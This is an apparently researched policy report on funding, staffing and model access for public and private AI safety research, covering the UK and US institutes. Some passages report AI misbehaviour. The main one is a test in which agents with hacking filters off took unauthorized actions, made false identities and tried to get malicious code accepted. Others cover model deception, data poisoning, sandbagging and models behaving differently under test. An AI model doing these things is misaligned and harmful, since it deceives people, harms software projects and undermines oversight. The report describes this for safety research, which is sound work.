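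Taking computing power from customers doesn't change the pace of progress. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives. But the lab also spends longer at each dangerous level, and customers wait longer for better models. The pace is proportional to the square root of the computing power used for capability research, so halving that share slows progress to about 71 percent of its former pace. This delays the finish by only about four months because the lab keeps adding chips.

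Gan's main finding is that whether it is cheaper to take extra safety computing from customers or from capability research depends on what happens to the lab's chips once capability research ends. If customers would then receive more than about 64 percent of all computing power, finishing that research early is worth a lot to them, so taking the computing from them now costs less. If they would receive less than that, slowing capability research is cheaper.

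The answer also depends on how much the lab already spends on research. When capability research takes more than 64 percent of computing power, slowing it is the cheaper way to pay for safety work, whatever happens afterwards. According to Gan, Anthropic's accounts show that serving paying customers made up at most 27 percent of its computing costs in the first half of 2026. The other 73 percent or more went to research, model development, internal use and free users. If capability research alone took more than 64 percent, Gan's rule implies that Anthropic should slow it to pay for more safety work, but the accounts do not separate research from the other uses.

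In the baseline, if customers give up 11.5 percent of their services during the 18 months, safety research can grow from 5 percent of computing power to about 15 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. Doing more of the safety work early lowers it to 51 percent. When the starting risk is 25 percent, the best schedule of this kind lowers it to 14 percent.

These numbers depend on two strong assumptions. The first is that half of what the lab learns about safety needs no dedicated computing power and the other half has diminishing returns, so tripling the share of computing power spent on safety speeds up learning by only about 36 percent. The second is that the danger ends when the lab reaches its final model. In a variant where the danger continues, a fixed rule with the same cost to customers leaves the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent.

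Gan's model assumes that a regulator makes the decision and the lab has no aims of its own. This is its most important assumption for the choice between public and private labs, because it means the model shows what would cost society least, not what a company would choose. According to the public-goods argument, the two may differ because the company and its customers would pay for extra safety work, while everyone would share the benefit. No rule now requires companies to do that work. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised to monitor their models and submit to audits, but did not commit any set amount of computing power to safety research.

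Gan also reports a rare figure for the share of its resources a company actually gives to safety. Using rough labels for each job, Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of its research computing went to safety in one week of 2026. If research took 73 percent of all its computing power, safety would have received about 4 percent of the total. That is about twice the Centre for Future Generations' industry figure of 2 percent, but it measures computing power rather than money, and Anthropic has an unusually strong reputation for safety.

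### Who decides what a public lab works on

A public lab with its own chips would have to satisfy several politicians and officials instead of paying customers.

The United States has the best-documented system. Congress sets a department's purposes in law, the department turns them into research programs, and Congress funds the programs each year. The Lab Commission (2015), a panel that Congress ordered to review the Department of Energy's 17 laboratories, wrote that the government is meant to decide what research the country needs, while the contractors that run most of the laboratories decide how to do it.

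The yearly budget gives officials detailed control over the labs' spending. Congress and the department divide the money into many small categories, and managers often need approval to move funds between them. When Congress fails to pass a budget on time, the labs run on temporary funding with even tighter rules. Department staff told the commission that one change in the law raised the number of separately controlled categories from 30 to more than 300.

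The laboratory's director has free use of only one research fund. Congress lowered the limit on this fund from 8 to 6 percent of the lab's budget in 2014, and a year later began applying the limit to each program separately. Small sums from the fund can help a lab attract much larger ones. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, projects costing $484,000 laid the groundwork for a $250 million federal bioenergy institute and a $500 million contract with the oil company BP.

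Under the same rule, the director of a public AI lab with an annual budget of €1 billion could spend at most €60 million on safety projects that the ministry had not asked for. The rest of the safety share, s, would depend on what legislators and officials wanted.

### Drift and micromanagement at the national labs

Two reviews of the American laboratories, twenty years apart, show how this works. When the Cold War ended, the weapons laboratories lost part of their purpose. The energy department asked a task force led by Robert Galvin, a former head of Motorola, to consider the future of its ten largest laboratories. Richard Nelson was a member. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board published the findings as *Alternative Futures for the Department of Energy National Laboratories* (1995), usually known as the Galvin report.

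The task force found the labs scrambling for "new missions", especially helping private industry, while important work remained in national security, energy and the environment. It judged that the labs had more money than those traditional missions required and were looking for new ones partly to avoid shrinking. It also objected that officials measured success by the number of agreements labs signed with companies rather than by what came of them.

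Federal policy contributed to the labs' drift. Physics Today reported that the panel opposed the Clinton administration's plan to push the labs into industrial partnerships to improve economic competitiveness. The GAO, which investigates federal programs for Congress, also found that the labs lacked clearly defined missions, in *Alternatives for Clearer Missions and Better Management at the National Laboratories* (1995). Its later report, *Clearer Missions and Better Management Are Needed at the National Laboratories* (1997), found that nearly everyone agreed the labs needed a sharper focus but that the department had still not achieved it.

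Galvin's task force was harsher about micromanagement. The department treated each laboratory as a collection of hundreds of projects, each with its own program manager. Contractors were supposed to run the labs, but officials made so many of the decisions that the government was close to running them itself, and an appendix gave about forty examples. The task force wanted to turn most of the labs into one or more nonprofit corporations, with trustees appointed by the president and a multiyear budget. The government would then buy research as a customer and stop telling the labs how to do it. Members disagreed about whether to include the weapons laboratories.

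The contractor system was still in place in 2015. The Lab Commission read more than 50 earlier reports and found that they repeated the same criticisms and recommendations, none of which had led to thorough change. Officials still required several layers of approval for routine decisions. Almost anyone in the chain could refuse a request, but only the person at the top could grant it, and each layer added more caution.

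The commission was more positive about the labs' missions than Galvin's task force had been. It found that the labs' research generally matched the department's missions and priorities, even though the department had no overall plan. The two panels were partly answering different questions, since Galvin's task force asked which missions the labs should have, while the commission mainly checked whether their research fit the missions the department had given them. A lab can do well on the commission's test and still do little safety research if the department doesn't prioritize safety.

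The commission also found large differences within the system. It praised the department's Office of Science, which oversees ten of the labs and has outside scientists review both the research and how officials choose it. In some other offices, concern for a lab's long-term health ranged from indifference to firm commitment, depending on the politicians in charge.

The National Energy Technology Laboratory was staffed by civil servants rather than a contractor. The commission found that it produced good research less consistently than the best of the other laboratories. Only about 10 percent of its funding went to its own research, and its director also had to manage a large contracting operation. One unusual lab is not enough evidence that civil-service research is worse, but the case is relevant to AI because the British and American institutes are civil-service bodies.

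In the first section's formula, drift reduces the safety share and micromanagement reduces productivity. The history gives more reason to worry about productivity, since two reviews twenty years apart found the same faults in oversight.

### Political control of the AI institutes

Governments have already redirected both of the leading AI institutes, although each is only about three years old. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

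The American government followed in June 2025, when the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The center's 2026 name refers to "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.

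Renaming an institute doesn't necessarily change its research. After its renaming, the British institute kept studying how models hide their abilities and began funding alignment research abroad. Its narrower remit dropped one subject, bias, but universities already do most of that research. The American center changed more.

In April 2026 the US government chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the center, and then changed its mind. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. But according to Mitchell, the Commerce Department said it chose Chris Fall, a former energy department official, while Burns was still going through the hiring process. Fall resigned after a few months. In November the head of the center's parent agency was filling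 in as director, according to ABC News.

By then someone in the government had also asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics fear the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. So far the center has continued testing models but has stopped publishing its research.

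The center's tests may not have had much influence inside the government either. Transformer reported that the center played only a minor part in two major decisions of 2026, the export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and the delay of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Commerce Department exists mainly to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict when it had to both promote and regulate nuclear power.

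No statute sets out the American center's duties, so the administration can change them without asking Congress. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill, would write them into law. That would make the center harder to abolish or redirect, but Congress would still decide its budget every year, and a president could still neglect it. Legal powers do not explain all the difference between the two countries. The British institute cannot regulate companies either, yet it works closely with other government agencies, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister.

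### Company safety teams

Company leaders can change course faster than ministers. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products.

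That October, OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. The team had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team in early 2023, and Meta broke up its Responsible AI team later that year, moving most of its members to generative AI. The teams at Microsoft and Meta dealt mainly with harm from existing products.

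Other companies expanded their safety work. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to lead similar research there. Google DeepMind's team for the safety of very advanced AI grew by more than a third in 2023 and by more than a third again in the first part of 2024. When a company closes a safety team, many of the researchers continue their work elsewhere, so the world loses less research than the company does. But the researchers lose time in the move, and unfinished projects may stay behind.

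Among these AI commitments, the British institute has the best record for its age. It survived a change of governing party in 2024 and has kept growing since. Ten months into its four-year pledge, OpenAI disbanded the team meant to carry it out. The American center still exists more than two years after that team ended, but its basic budget is flat, it has no permanent director, and its purpose has changed with each administration. But Google DeepMind was publishing safety research years before either government had an institute.

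Whether a commitment lasted depended on more than ownership. The British institute and Google DeepMind's safety team both had continuing budgets and permanent staff, while OpenAI's pledge depended heavily on two senior people. A government seldom closes a research body but can change its purpose, whereas a company can drop a safety program within days, and outsiders may find out only when the researchers leave.

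## Pay, recruitment and staff losses

Public labs have to compete with companies for the same small group of people. The labs' pay, hiring speed and staff retention affect productivity, the p in the first section's formula. They also affect displaced work, D, because many of the best candidates already do safety research elsewhere.

### What each employer pays

The UK's AI Security Institute pays well above normal civil-service rates. Its job advertisement *Misuse Red Team*, which closed on September 30, 2026, offered £65,000 to £145,000 for researchers who attack models' safeguards. At the top level, £74,605 is base salary and £70,395 is a "technical allowance", which staff receive as ordinary pay. The government also contributes 28.97 percent of base salary to a pension, or about £21,600 a year at that level.

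Another of the institute's advertisements, *Research Scientist, AISI*, lists the same total salaries at the three levels it covers, but base salaries 8 to 10 percent lower. The lower base pay suggests that this advertisement is older. If so, the institute has raised base pay and cut the allowance by the same amount, leaving total pay unchanged.

These salaries are still high for a British public lab. In August 2026 The Alan Turing Institute (2026), a publicly funded center for AI and data science, advertised fixed-term research posts at about £45,500 to £58,500.

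The American rules are tighter. Each grade of the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale, has ten steps. The top grade in Washington starts at $169,279 in 2026, according to OPM, the federal personnel office. Pay rises by about $5,640 a step until it reaches a legal cap of $197,200 at the sixth step. Without the cap, the tenth step would pay about $220,000.

The US center belongs to the Department of Commerce, whose pay bands stop at $197,200, according to the department's *Standard Pay Tables* (2026). NIST's *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* (2026) offered $121,785 to $197,200 for a research post at the center in February. Members of the Senior Executive Service, who run federal agencies, can earn up to $228,000.

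Contractor-run national labs can pay more because the contractor sets salaries and the government reimburses the cost. The Department of Energy checks that pay is reasonable for the market, and federal law limits how much of any one person's pay a contractor can charge to the government. That limit was $646,000 for 2024, more than three times the civil-service cap. Most lab scientists earn far less, but a public AI lab with the same legal form could make offers that the US center can't.

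CERN sets its own salaries because it is a treaty organization, and its staff pay no national income tax on them. In recent years it has offered early-career research fellows roughly 6,000 to 7,000 Swiss francs a month.

Frontier companies pay several times as much. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who would lead its work on severe risks from its models, at $555,000 a year plus equity. Anthropic advertised for interpretability researchers that year at salaries of $315,000 to $560,000, also before equity. Equity can be worth more than salary. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. A typical safety researcher may get much less, since the average covers all staff and a few very large awards raise it.

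| Employer | Post | Yearly pay | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Researcher, levels 3 to 7 | £65,000–£145,000 (about $87,000–$195,000) | September 2026 |
| Alan Turing Institute | Fixed-term researcher | £45,500–£58,500 (about $61,000–$78,000) | August 2026 |
| US center | Research scientist | $121,785–$197,200 | February 2026 |
| CERN | Research fellow | About 72,000–84,000 Swiss francs, tax-free | Recent years |
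| Anthropic | Interpretability researcher | $315,000–$560,000 plus equity | 2025 |
| OpenAI | Head of preparedness | $555,000 plus equity | December 2025 |

The posts differ in seniority, so the table is only a rough guide. The top salaries at the British and American institutes are almost equal in dollars, but the British salary is more competitive locally because technical jobs in London generally pay less than those in the United States.

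The UK institute could afford to pay its technical staff more. If it had 100 of them and paid each the top salary, salaries and pensions would cost about £16.7 million a year, a quarter of its £66 million budget. It could double those salaries and still have about half the budget left. But ministers would have to defend paying a researcher far more than the officials who run their departments.

### Hiring outside the normal rules

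British law normally requires the civil service to hire on merit after a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, can exempt an appointment if the needs of the civil service justify it or if it lets the service take part in a government employment program. The commission has ten categories of exemption. Civil Service Commission (2024) guidance lets departments approve exemptions of up to two years themselves for jobs below the senior grade known as Pay Band 2.

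The institute needed more than this because its candidates were used to going from application to first day at work in about a week. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the solution the two bodies developed from 2024. Under a "Class Approval", the commission approves a type of job and a way of filling it, and the institute can then hire a limited number of people on those terms. Candidates still go through several technical and behavioral interviews. The institute reports regularly on whom it hires, and the commission publishes the names of people hired this way for the most senior jobs. After the pilot went well, the commission raised the number of exemptions and offered the method to other public bodies.

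The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists the institute's head of testing, appointed for 24 months, and its head of alignment as exemptions from open competition. The list overstates how many people skipped a competition, because the commission counts every secondment (a temporary loan from another employer) as an exemption, even when the person won an open competition. DSIT, the institute's parent department, wrote in its *Response* to a question about such hiring that many of its recent exemptions were for the institute's technical staff.

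These exemptions cover the hiring competition, not the salary. The institute can pay its allowance because the government separately placed its research jobs outside the standard pay framework for digital and data staff. The US center has flexibility only in how it hires. NIST filled the research post it advertised in February under "direct-hire authority", which lets an agency skip much of the usual process when it faces a severe shortage of candidates. This speeds up hiring, but the salary cap still applies.

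Security rules also shrink the pool of candidates. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the middle levels of security clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. Not every job needs clearance, and the institute may be able to hire people of any nationality for technical work. A network with sites in several countries would have an advantage, since a researcher who could not get clearance in one country might already have it in another.

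### What scientists will give up in order to publish

Public labs have never matched the best private salaries, but good scientists work in them anyway. The economist Scott Stern studied one possible reason in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by measuring how much pay scientists give up for a job that lets them take part in open science, for instance by publishing their results.

Comparing different scientists' salaries gives a misleading estimate of how much pay they give up for the freedom to publish, because the most able tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. Suppose a strong scientist is offered $100,000 with the right to publish or $125,000 without it, and a weaker one is offered $64,000 or $80,000 on the same terms. If the stronger scientist takes the job with publishing rights and the weaker one takes the job without them, a survey would find that the first kind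 of job pays $100,000 and the second $80,000, even though each scientist was offered 20 percent less for the job with publishing rights.

Stern avoided this problem by collecting the offers that biologists finishing their postdoctoral work received before they accepted a job, and comparing offers made to the same person. In simplified form, his model is

ln(wᵢⱼ) = aᵢ + b × Sᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is the salary that employer j offers to scientist i, and Sᵢⱼ measures how far the job allows open science. The term aᵢ captures everything about the scientist that affects all of his or her offers, including ability, and eᵢⱼ is the remaining variation. A negative b means that the same person gets a lower salary offer when the job allows more science.

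Stern found that job offers that included the right to publish paid roughly a fifth to a quarter less than other offers to the same person. The result held when he excluded offers from universities, so it does not simply reflect low academic pay. It disappeared when he compared offers to different people without accounting for differences between them.

If researchers would accept 25 percent less pay for the freedom to publish, that would help a public AI lab recruit, but not nearly enough. They would take the American pay cap of $197,200 over a company offer of up to about $263,000. But moving from a $555,000 job to the cap means a cut of 64 percent, or 80 percent if equity brings the company's offer to $1 million. Stern studied much smaller gaps among young biologists, so his estimate is weak evidence about gaps this large. Companies also let their safety researchers publish a good deal,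 and a public lab that handles classified material may not, so researchers might not gain any freedom to publish by moving.

*The Price of Silence*, a later survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, found that the extra pay they would want for giving up publishing varied widely, with some wanting none. Those who published mainly to advance knowledge wanted more than those who did it for their careers, and more able and better-trained scientists also wanted more. A public lab that needs 100 people can look for scientists who care most about open science, and this evidence suggests they may be better than average.

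Able science and engineering graduates who join startups earn about 20 percent less than their peers at established firms, according to ESMT Berlin's *Talented scientists and engineers join technology startups for love of the job*. They accept lower pay because they value independence and the chance to work on the newest technology. AI companies can offer that technology more easily than most public labs can.

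The UK institute shows that public service can attract people too. Its technical staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with bringing top technical people into government despite lower salaries. But finding a hundred or so people willing to take a large pay cut does not prove that a network could find a thousand.

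### Who leaves

In 2005 the GAO judged that the contractors running the nuclear weapons labs had generally effective methods of recruiting and retaining people with critical skills. Public AI labs would find it harder to keep staff, because nuclear weapons designers have almost nowhere else to work, while an AI safety researcher at a public lab can usually find a company willing to pay several times as much.

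The US center has had trouble keeping its leaders. Chris Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months as director, the second director to leave that year (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In October, Reuters cited a report by the news website The Information that the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. They would still work for the government, but their departure would be a noticeable loss for a center with money for at most about 40 people. ABC News mentions other departures without giving a number. Political conflict explains more of this turnover than pay does, since Fall and his predecessor both knew the salary when they took the job.

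Stress is the best-documented problem at the UK institute. The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that several of the institute's staff had taken leave because of mental-health difficulties. *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we making a monster?") (이, 2026), a South Korean newspaper article about that report, adds that researchers who study the dangers of AI described anxiety and burnout, and that AI developers had also taken sick leave or quit. "Several" people could be a small part of the institute's staff. Surveys of doctoral students also find high rates of anxiety and depression, so research in general may cause some of the strain. But people who test whether a model could help someone build a weapon may well find it harder to stop thinking about their work than most scientists do.

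The institute also loses staff because some appointments are time-limited. Someone hired on a two-year exemption in 2024 would have reached the limit in 2026, and would normally need to win an open competition to stay. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute listed eight openings, including one for people interested in becoming its research director. The listings don't show whether anyone left or why, and none of these reports gives the share of staff who leave each year.

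Companies also lose researchers over the dangers of AI. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher left partly to write poetry, and an OpenAI researcher left the same week over ethical concerns, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). Jacob Coxon, who worked on training methods at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned publicly in September. Fortune (2026) quotes him as writing that "neither company is acting responsibly." Coxon did not work mainly on safety, and three resignations are very few for companies of this size.

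People like these matter for public labs because they have already decided to leave. Hiring a safety researcher who would otherwise have stayed at a company takes that person's work away from the company, while hiring one who was about to quit the field keeps them in it.

### When hiring adds research

An invented example shows how much a public network's effect on the amount of safety research depends on where its recruits come from. A new network hires 100 researchers, 60 from company safety teams and 40 who did no safety research before. Each is 70% as productive as a researcher at a company, perhaps because the network has fewer chips or slower access to new models. The companies fill half of the 60 vacancies with people who are as good as those who left and were not doing safety research before.

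If one unit is the yearly output of one company researcher, the network produces 100 × 0.7 = 70 units. The companies lose 60 units and regain 30, a net loss of 30. The world therefore gains 70 − 30 = 40 units, compared with the 70 that the network's own annual report would show.

The general formula is

net gain = N × q − M × (1 − f)

where N is the number of researchers hired, q is their productivity compared with company researchers, M is the number who came from company safety teams and would have stayed, and f is the share of vacancies the companies fill. The second term is D, measured here in researchers' output and not yet in released findings.

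| Case | Network produces | Companies lose | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 from companies, half replaced | 70 | 30 | +40 |
| 60 from companies, none replaced | 70 | 60 | +10 |
| 100 from companies, half replaced | 70 | 50 | +20 |
| 100 from companies, none replaced | 70 | 100 | −30 |
| 60 from companies, half replaced, productivity 0.25 | 25 | 30 | −5 |
| None from companies | 70 | 0 | +70 |

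If 60 recruits come from companies and the companies replace half of them, the network reduces total safety research only if its researchers are less than 0.3 times as productive as they would be at a company. That would take a very badly run lab, or one without useful models to study. If all 100 come from companies, the companies have to replace at least 30 of them to keep total safety research from falling. It is hard to predict whether they would. A company that sees safety research as useful to its products will probably refill the jobs, while one that kept the team mainly to satisfy a few senior researchers may not do so once those researchers have left.

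The replacements may not be new to the field either. If companies fill their 30 vacancies with safety researchers from universities, and nobody takes over the university work, the loss moves to the universities. If university researchers are as productive as company ones, the gain then falls from 40 to 10. Companies would probably hire some people from other fields and some from universities, so the gain would be between 10 and 40.

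The net gain also depends on the quality of the recruits. Suppose the 60 people from companies are each twice as productive as an average company researcher, and their 30 replacements are average. The companies then lose 120 − 30 = 90 units. If the network's recruits all keep 0.7 of their former or potential output, it produces 84 units from the 60 and 28 from the other 40, or 112 in total. The net gain is 22, about half of the original 40, even though the network itself produces much more than in the earlier example.

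Secrecy can also turn the net gain into a loss. In the first case, the network produces 70 units and the companies lose 30, so less research is released overall if the share of findings the network releases is below about 43 percent of the share the companies release. The example also assumes that output depends only on people, which will become less accurate as AI systems do more of the research.

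### Ways to hire without draining company teams

A network can improve these numbers by hiring different people or by offering different terms. Governments have used most of these options, but few have measured how much research resulted.

Secondments let researchers come for a year or two and then return to their old jobs. The UK institute takes civil servants on loan and staff on secondment from certain other public bodies. DSIT says that significant numbers of secondees are typical of its work. The home employer loses the researcher only temporarily, and the researcher may return with new skills. Secondments from AI companies are riskier because secondees might have to test their employer's models or might learn a rival's secrets. A network could avoid most of this risk by having them work on general methods rather than tests of particular products.

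Fixed terms suit people who want to do public work for a while but not for a whole career. At CERN, fellows usually stay for two or three years, and most new staff start on limited contracts. Many then go back to universities in the member states, which is part of the reason those states pay for the lab. But people leave just as they become most useful. This may matter little for a testing lab, because someone who has spent two years finding faults in models can leave good tools behind. A lab that plans to study one difficult question for ten years needs permanent staff.

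Joint posts with universities can attract people who would not join the civil service. Through one program, NIST pays universities to supply researchers for its projects. NIST's *PREP Research Associate* (2026) advertised one of these posts in August, for a scientist working on AI, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Another, NIST's *Assistant Research Scientist*, paid $60,000 to $120,000. That salary range will not attract many people away from Anthropic, which is an advantage here. The US center also planned to use guest researchers and work with nonprofits, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. The center has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders can't tell how well this has worked.

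Grants fund researchers without requiring them to change employers. The UK institute's Alignment Project drew far more applications than it could fund, so many people outside the companies want to do this work. If its grants average £450,000, each costs about as much as employing a researcher at the institute's highest level for two years and eight months. A grant displaces almost no company research, but it can waste money if the recipient would have done the same project anyway, and it can displace useful work in another field.

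Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the institute should not become a research funder, to avoid overstretching its technical staff, who are its most valuable asset. Choosing among hundreds of proposals does take expert time, but a network's scientists could spend a few weeks a year picking projects and leave contracts and payments to an existing research council.

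## Access to frontier models and computing power

A researcher at a public lab needs models to study and chips to run them on. Safety teams at frontier companies can get both from their employer. A public lab has to download models, buy access or ask for it, and what it can get affects its productivity, which is p in the first section's formula.

### What different kinds of research need

Some safety research requires only a model's answers. To find out how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, researchers can open an account, ask it several thousand questions and have doctors grade the answers. Any public lab can do this alone. But the company's safeguards stay on, so the lab learns much more about how the product behaves than about what the underlying model could do without them.

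Other work requires the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and uses to compute its answers. Interpretability researchers record what happens inside a model, alter parts of it and see how its answers change. Researchers also need the weights to measure how easily further training could remove a model's safeguards.

A public lab can test an open-weight model without asking anyone for permission. In April 2026 CAISI, the US center, ran the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud chips, using an agent from the UK institute's Inspect toolkit. According to DeepSeek's own results, the model was about two months behind the best American models. The center's tests, some of them unpublished, indicated a gap of about eight months.

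The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models private, so outsiders need the companies' help to study those models closely. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, had 10 business days with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release and could read the model's written reasoning. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

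*UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (eWeek, 2026) reports that the UK institute had a different kind of access in July 2026. The institute tested agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after the companies' filters for hacking requests, called cyber classifiers, had been switched off. The agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent created false online identities and tried unsuccessfully to persuade a volunteer on a real software project to accept malicious code. An ordinary customer probably could not have run these tests, because the filters would have stopped the agents early.

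Even this is far less access than company staff have. To find out when a frontier model began to deceive its users, researchers would need its weights and copies of it saved at different stages of training.

The most demanding studies involve changing how a model is trained. For the data-poisoning study by the UK institute and Anthropic, for example, researchers had to train models on data containing planted examples. A public lab can do such work alone on small models, but checking that the result holds for a frontier model requires a frontier training run.

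| What the research needs | Example | Can a public lab do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Published outputs | Counting a chatbot's medical errors | Yes |
| Open weights | Measuring how easily users can remove safeguards | Yes, but not on the most capable models |
| A closed model with its filters off | The UK institute's tests of hacking agents | No, the company has to agree |
| Frontier weights and training records | Finding when a model began to deceive | No, the company has to agree |
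| Training a small model | Testing the effect of poisoned data | Yes |
| Training a frontier model | Repeating that test at full scale | Only if it builds frontier models |

### The White House request of September 2026

Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the UK institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. It did well without that power for almost three years. In July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute was getting the main new models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

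By then the US government was taking more control over who could use new American models. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was choosing which companies could use the latest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI. Over the summer, the administration also banned exports of an earlier generation of Mythos, but later restored access.

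At the start of September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, only to some American organizations. This was the first time the company had bypassed the UK AI Security Institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). The institute did test OpenAI's Astra that same week.

On September 22 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the models named in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico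 that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Such a policy is hard to reconcile with the institute's test of Astra, unless American reviewers had already finished testing it.

Narayan lobbied privately to get the decision changed. On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed it. According to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), the institute could again get unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

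The usual figure of 17 days is the time between the two newspaper reports. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic had released it more than five weeks before the reversal. The institute lost the chance to find faults in Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models before release, but it could presumably study them as a customer once they were on sale. It could not do that with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic did not sell to the public. METR, a private American group, had already tested Mythos 5.1, so access seems to have depended more on being American than on being public or private.

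The US reversal allows companies to share models with Britain but does not require them to, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, had called in July for a regulator with power to compel access and set conditions for release. Narayan has not ruled out a law.

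Such a law might not have helped much in September. Britain could stop a company from selling an untested model there, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 in Britain. The companies behind the other models would have had to choose between two governments, and their offices, staff and most of their chips are in the United States.

Losing access would also make hiring harder. The UK AI Security Institute offers recruits "priority access to top models", which partly makes up for the lower pay.

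### How far behind open-weight models are

A public lab that cannot get a closed model can still study open ones, but these are less capable. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in hacking skills at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The higher figure comes from a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in this attack as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The institute considers this second result weaker evidence because the institute has only a few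 simulated networks, and it warns against applying either result to other skills.

The American center estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind the frontier across five fields, including mathematics and software engineering. The British institute estimated that the same model was five months behind on short hacking tasks. A lag of four to eight months therefore fits most of the evidence from mid-2026.

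The gap may have widened since then. In April two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that the UK institute had seen, and GLM-5.2 did not match them. In July the British and American testers jointly examined a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3. In the network attack it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers also gave the models 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The best models ran their own code in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

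The lag matters less for general methods than for findings about one model's behavior, which go out of date much sooner. If a team spends six months studying an open model that was six months behind the frontier when it started, its published results will describe a model about a year behind. But if the team has developed a general method, such as a way to detect sandbagging, it can quickly repeat the work on a newer open model, and companies can try the method on their own models.

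Some behavior may not appear in weaker models. For example, a model that cannot detect tests cannot behave better during them than at other times. Studying an open model also cannot establish whether a particular closed model is safe to release.

The lag also understates the companies' advantage, because the institute measured it from release dates. Company staff can study a new model before its release, while it is still in training.

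The lag between closed and open models is useful to a lab with access to the closed ones. A dangerous skill that appears in a closed model today may appear in an open one four to eight months later, and once an open model is released, nobody can withdraw it or reliably keep safeguards on it. Testing the closed model early gives governments and network defenders those months to prepare.

### Public and private computing power

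Davies and Vipra (2025), writing for the Ada Lovelace Institute, define "public compute" as any government-funded scheme that gives particular groups access to computing power, from buying chips to handing out vouchers for commercial clouds. Computing power is usually compared in H100 equivalents, where one equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents and Anthropic probably had 1 million or more, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group. Epoch AI expected the two companies' computing power to grow about fourfold in 2026, to roughly 7 million and 4 million H100 equivalents respectively.

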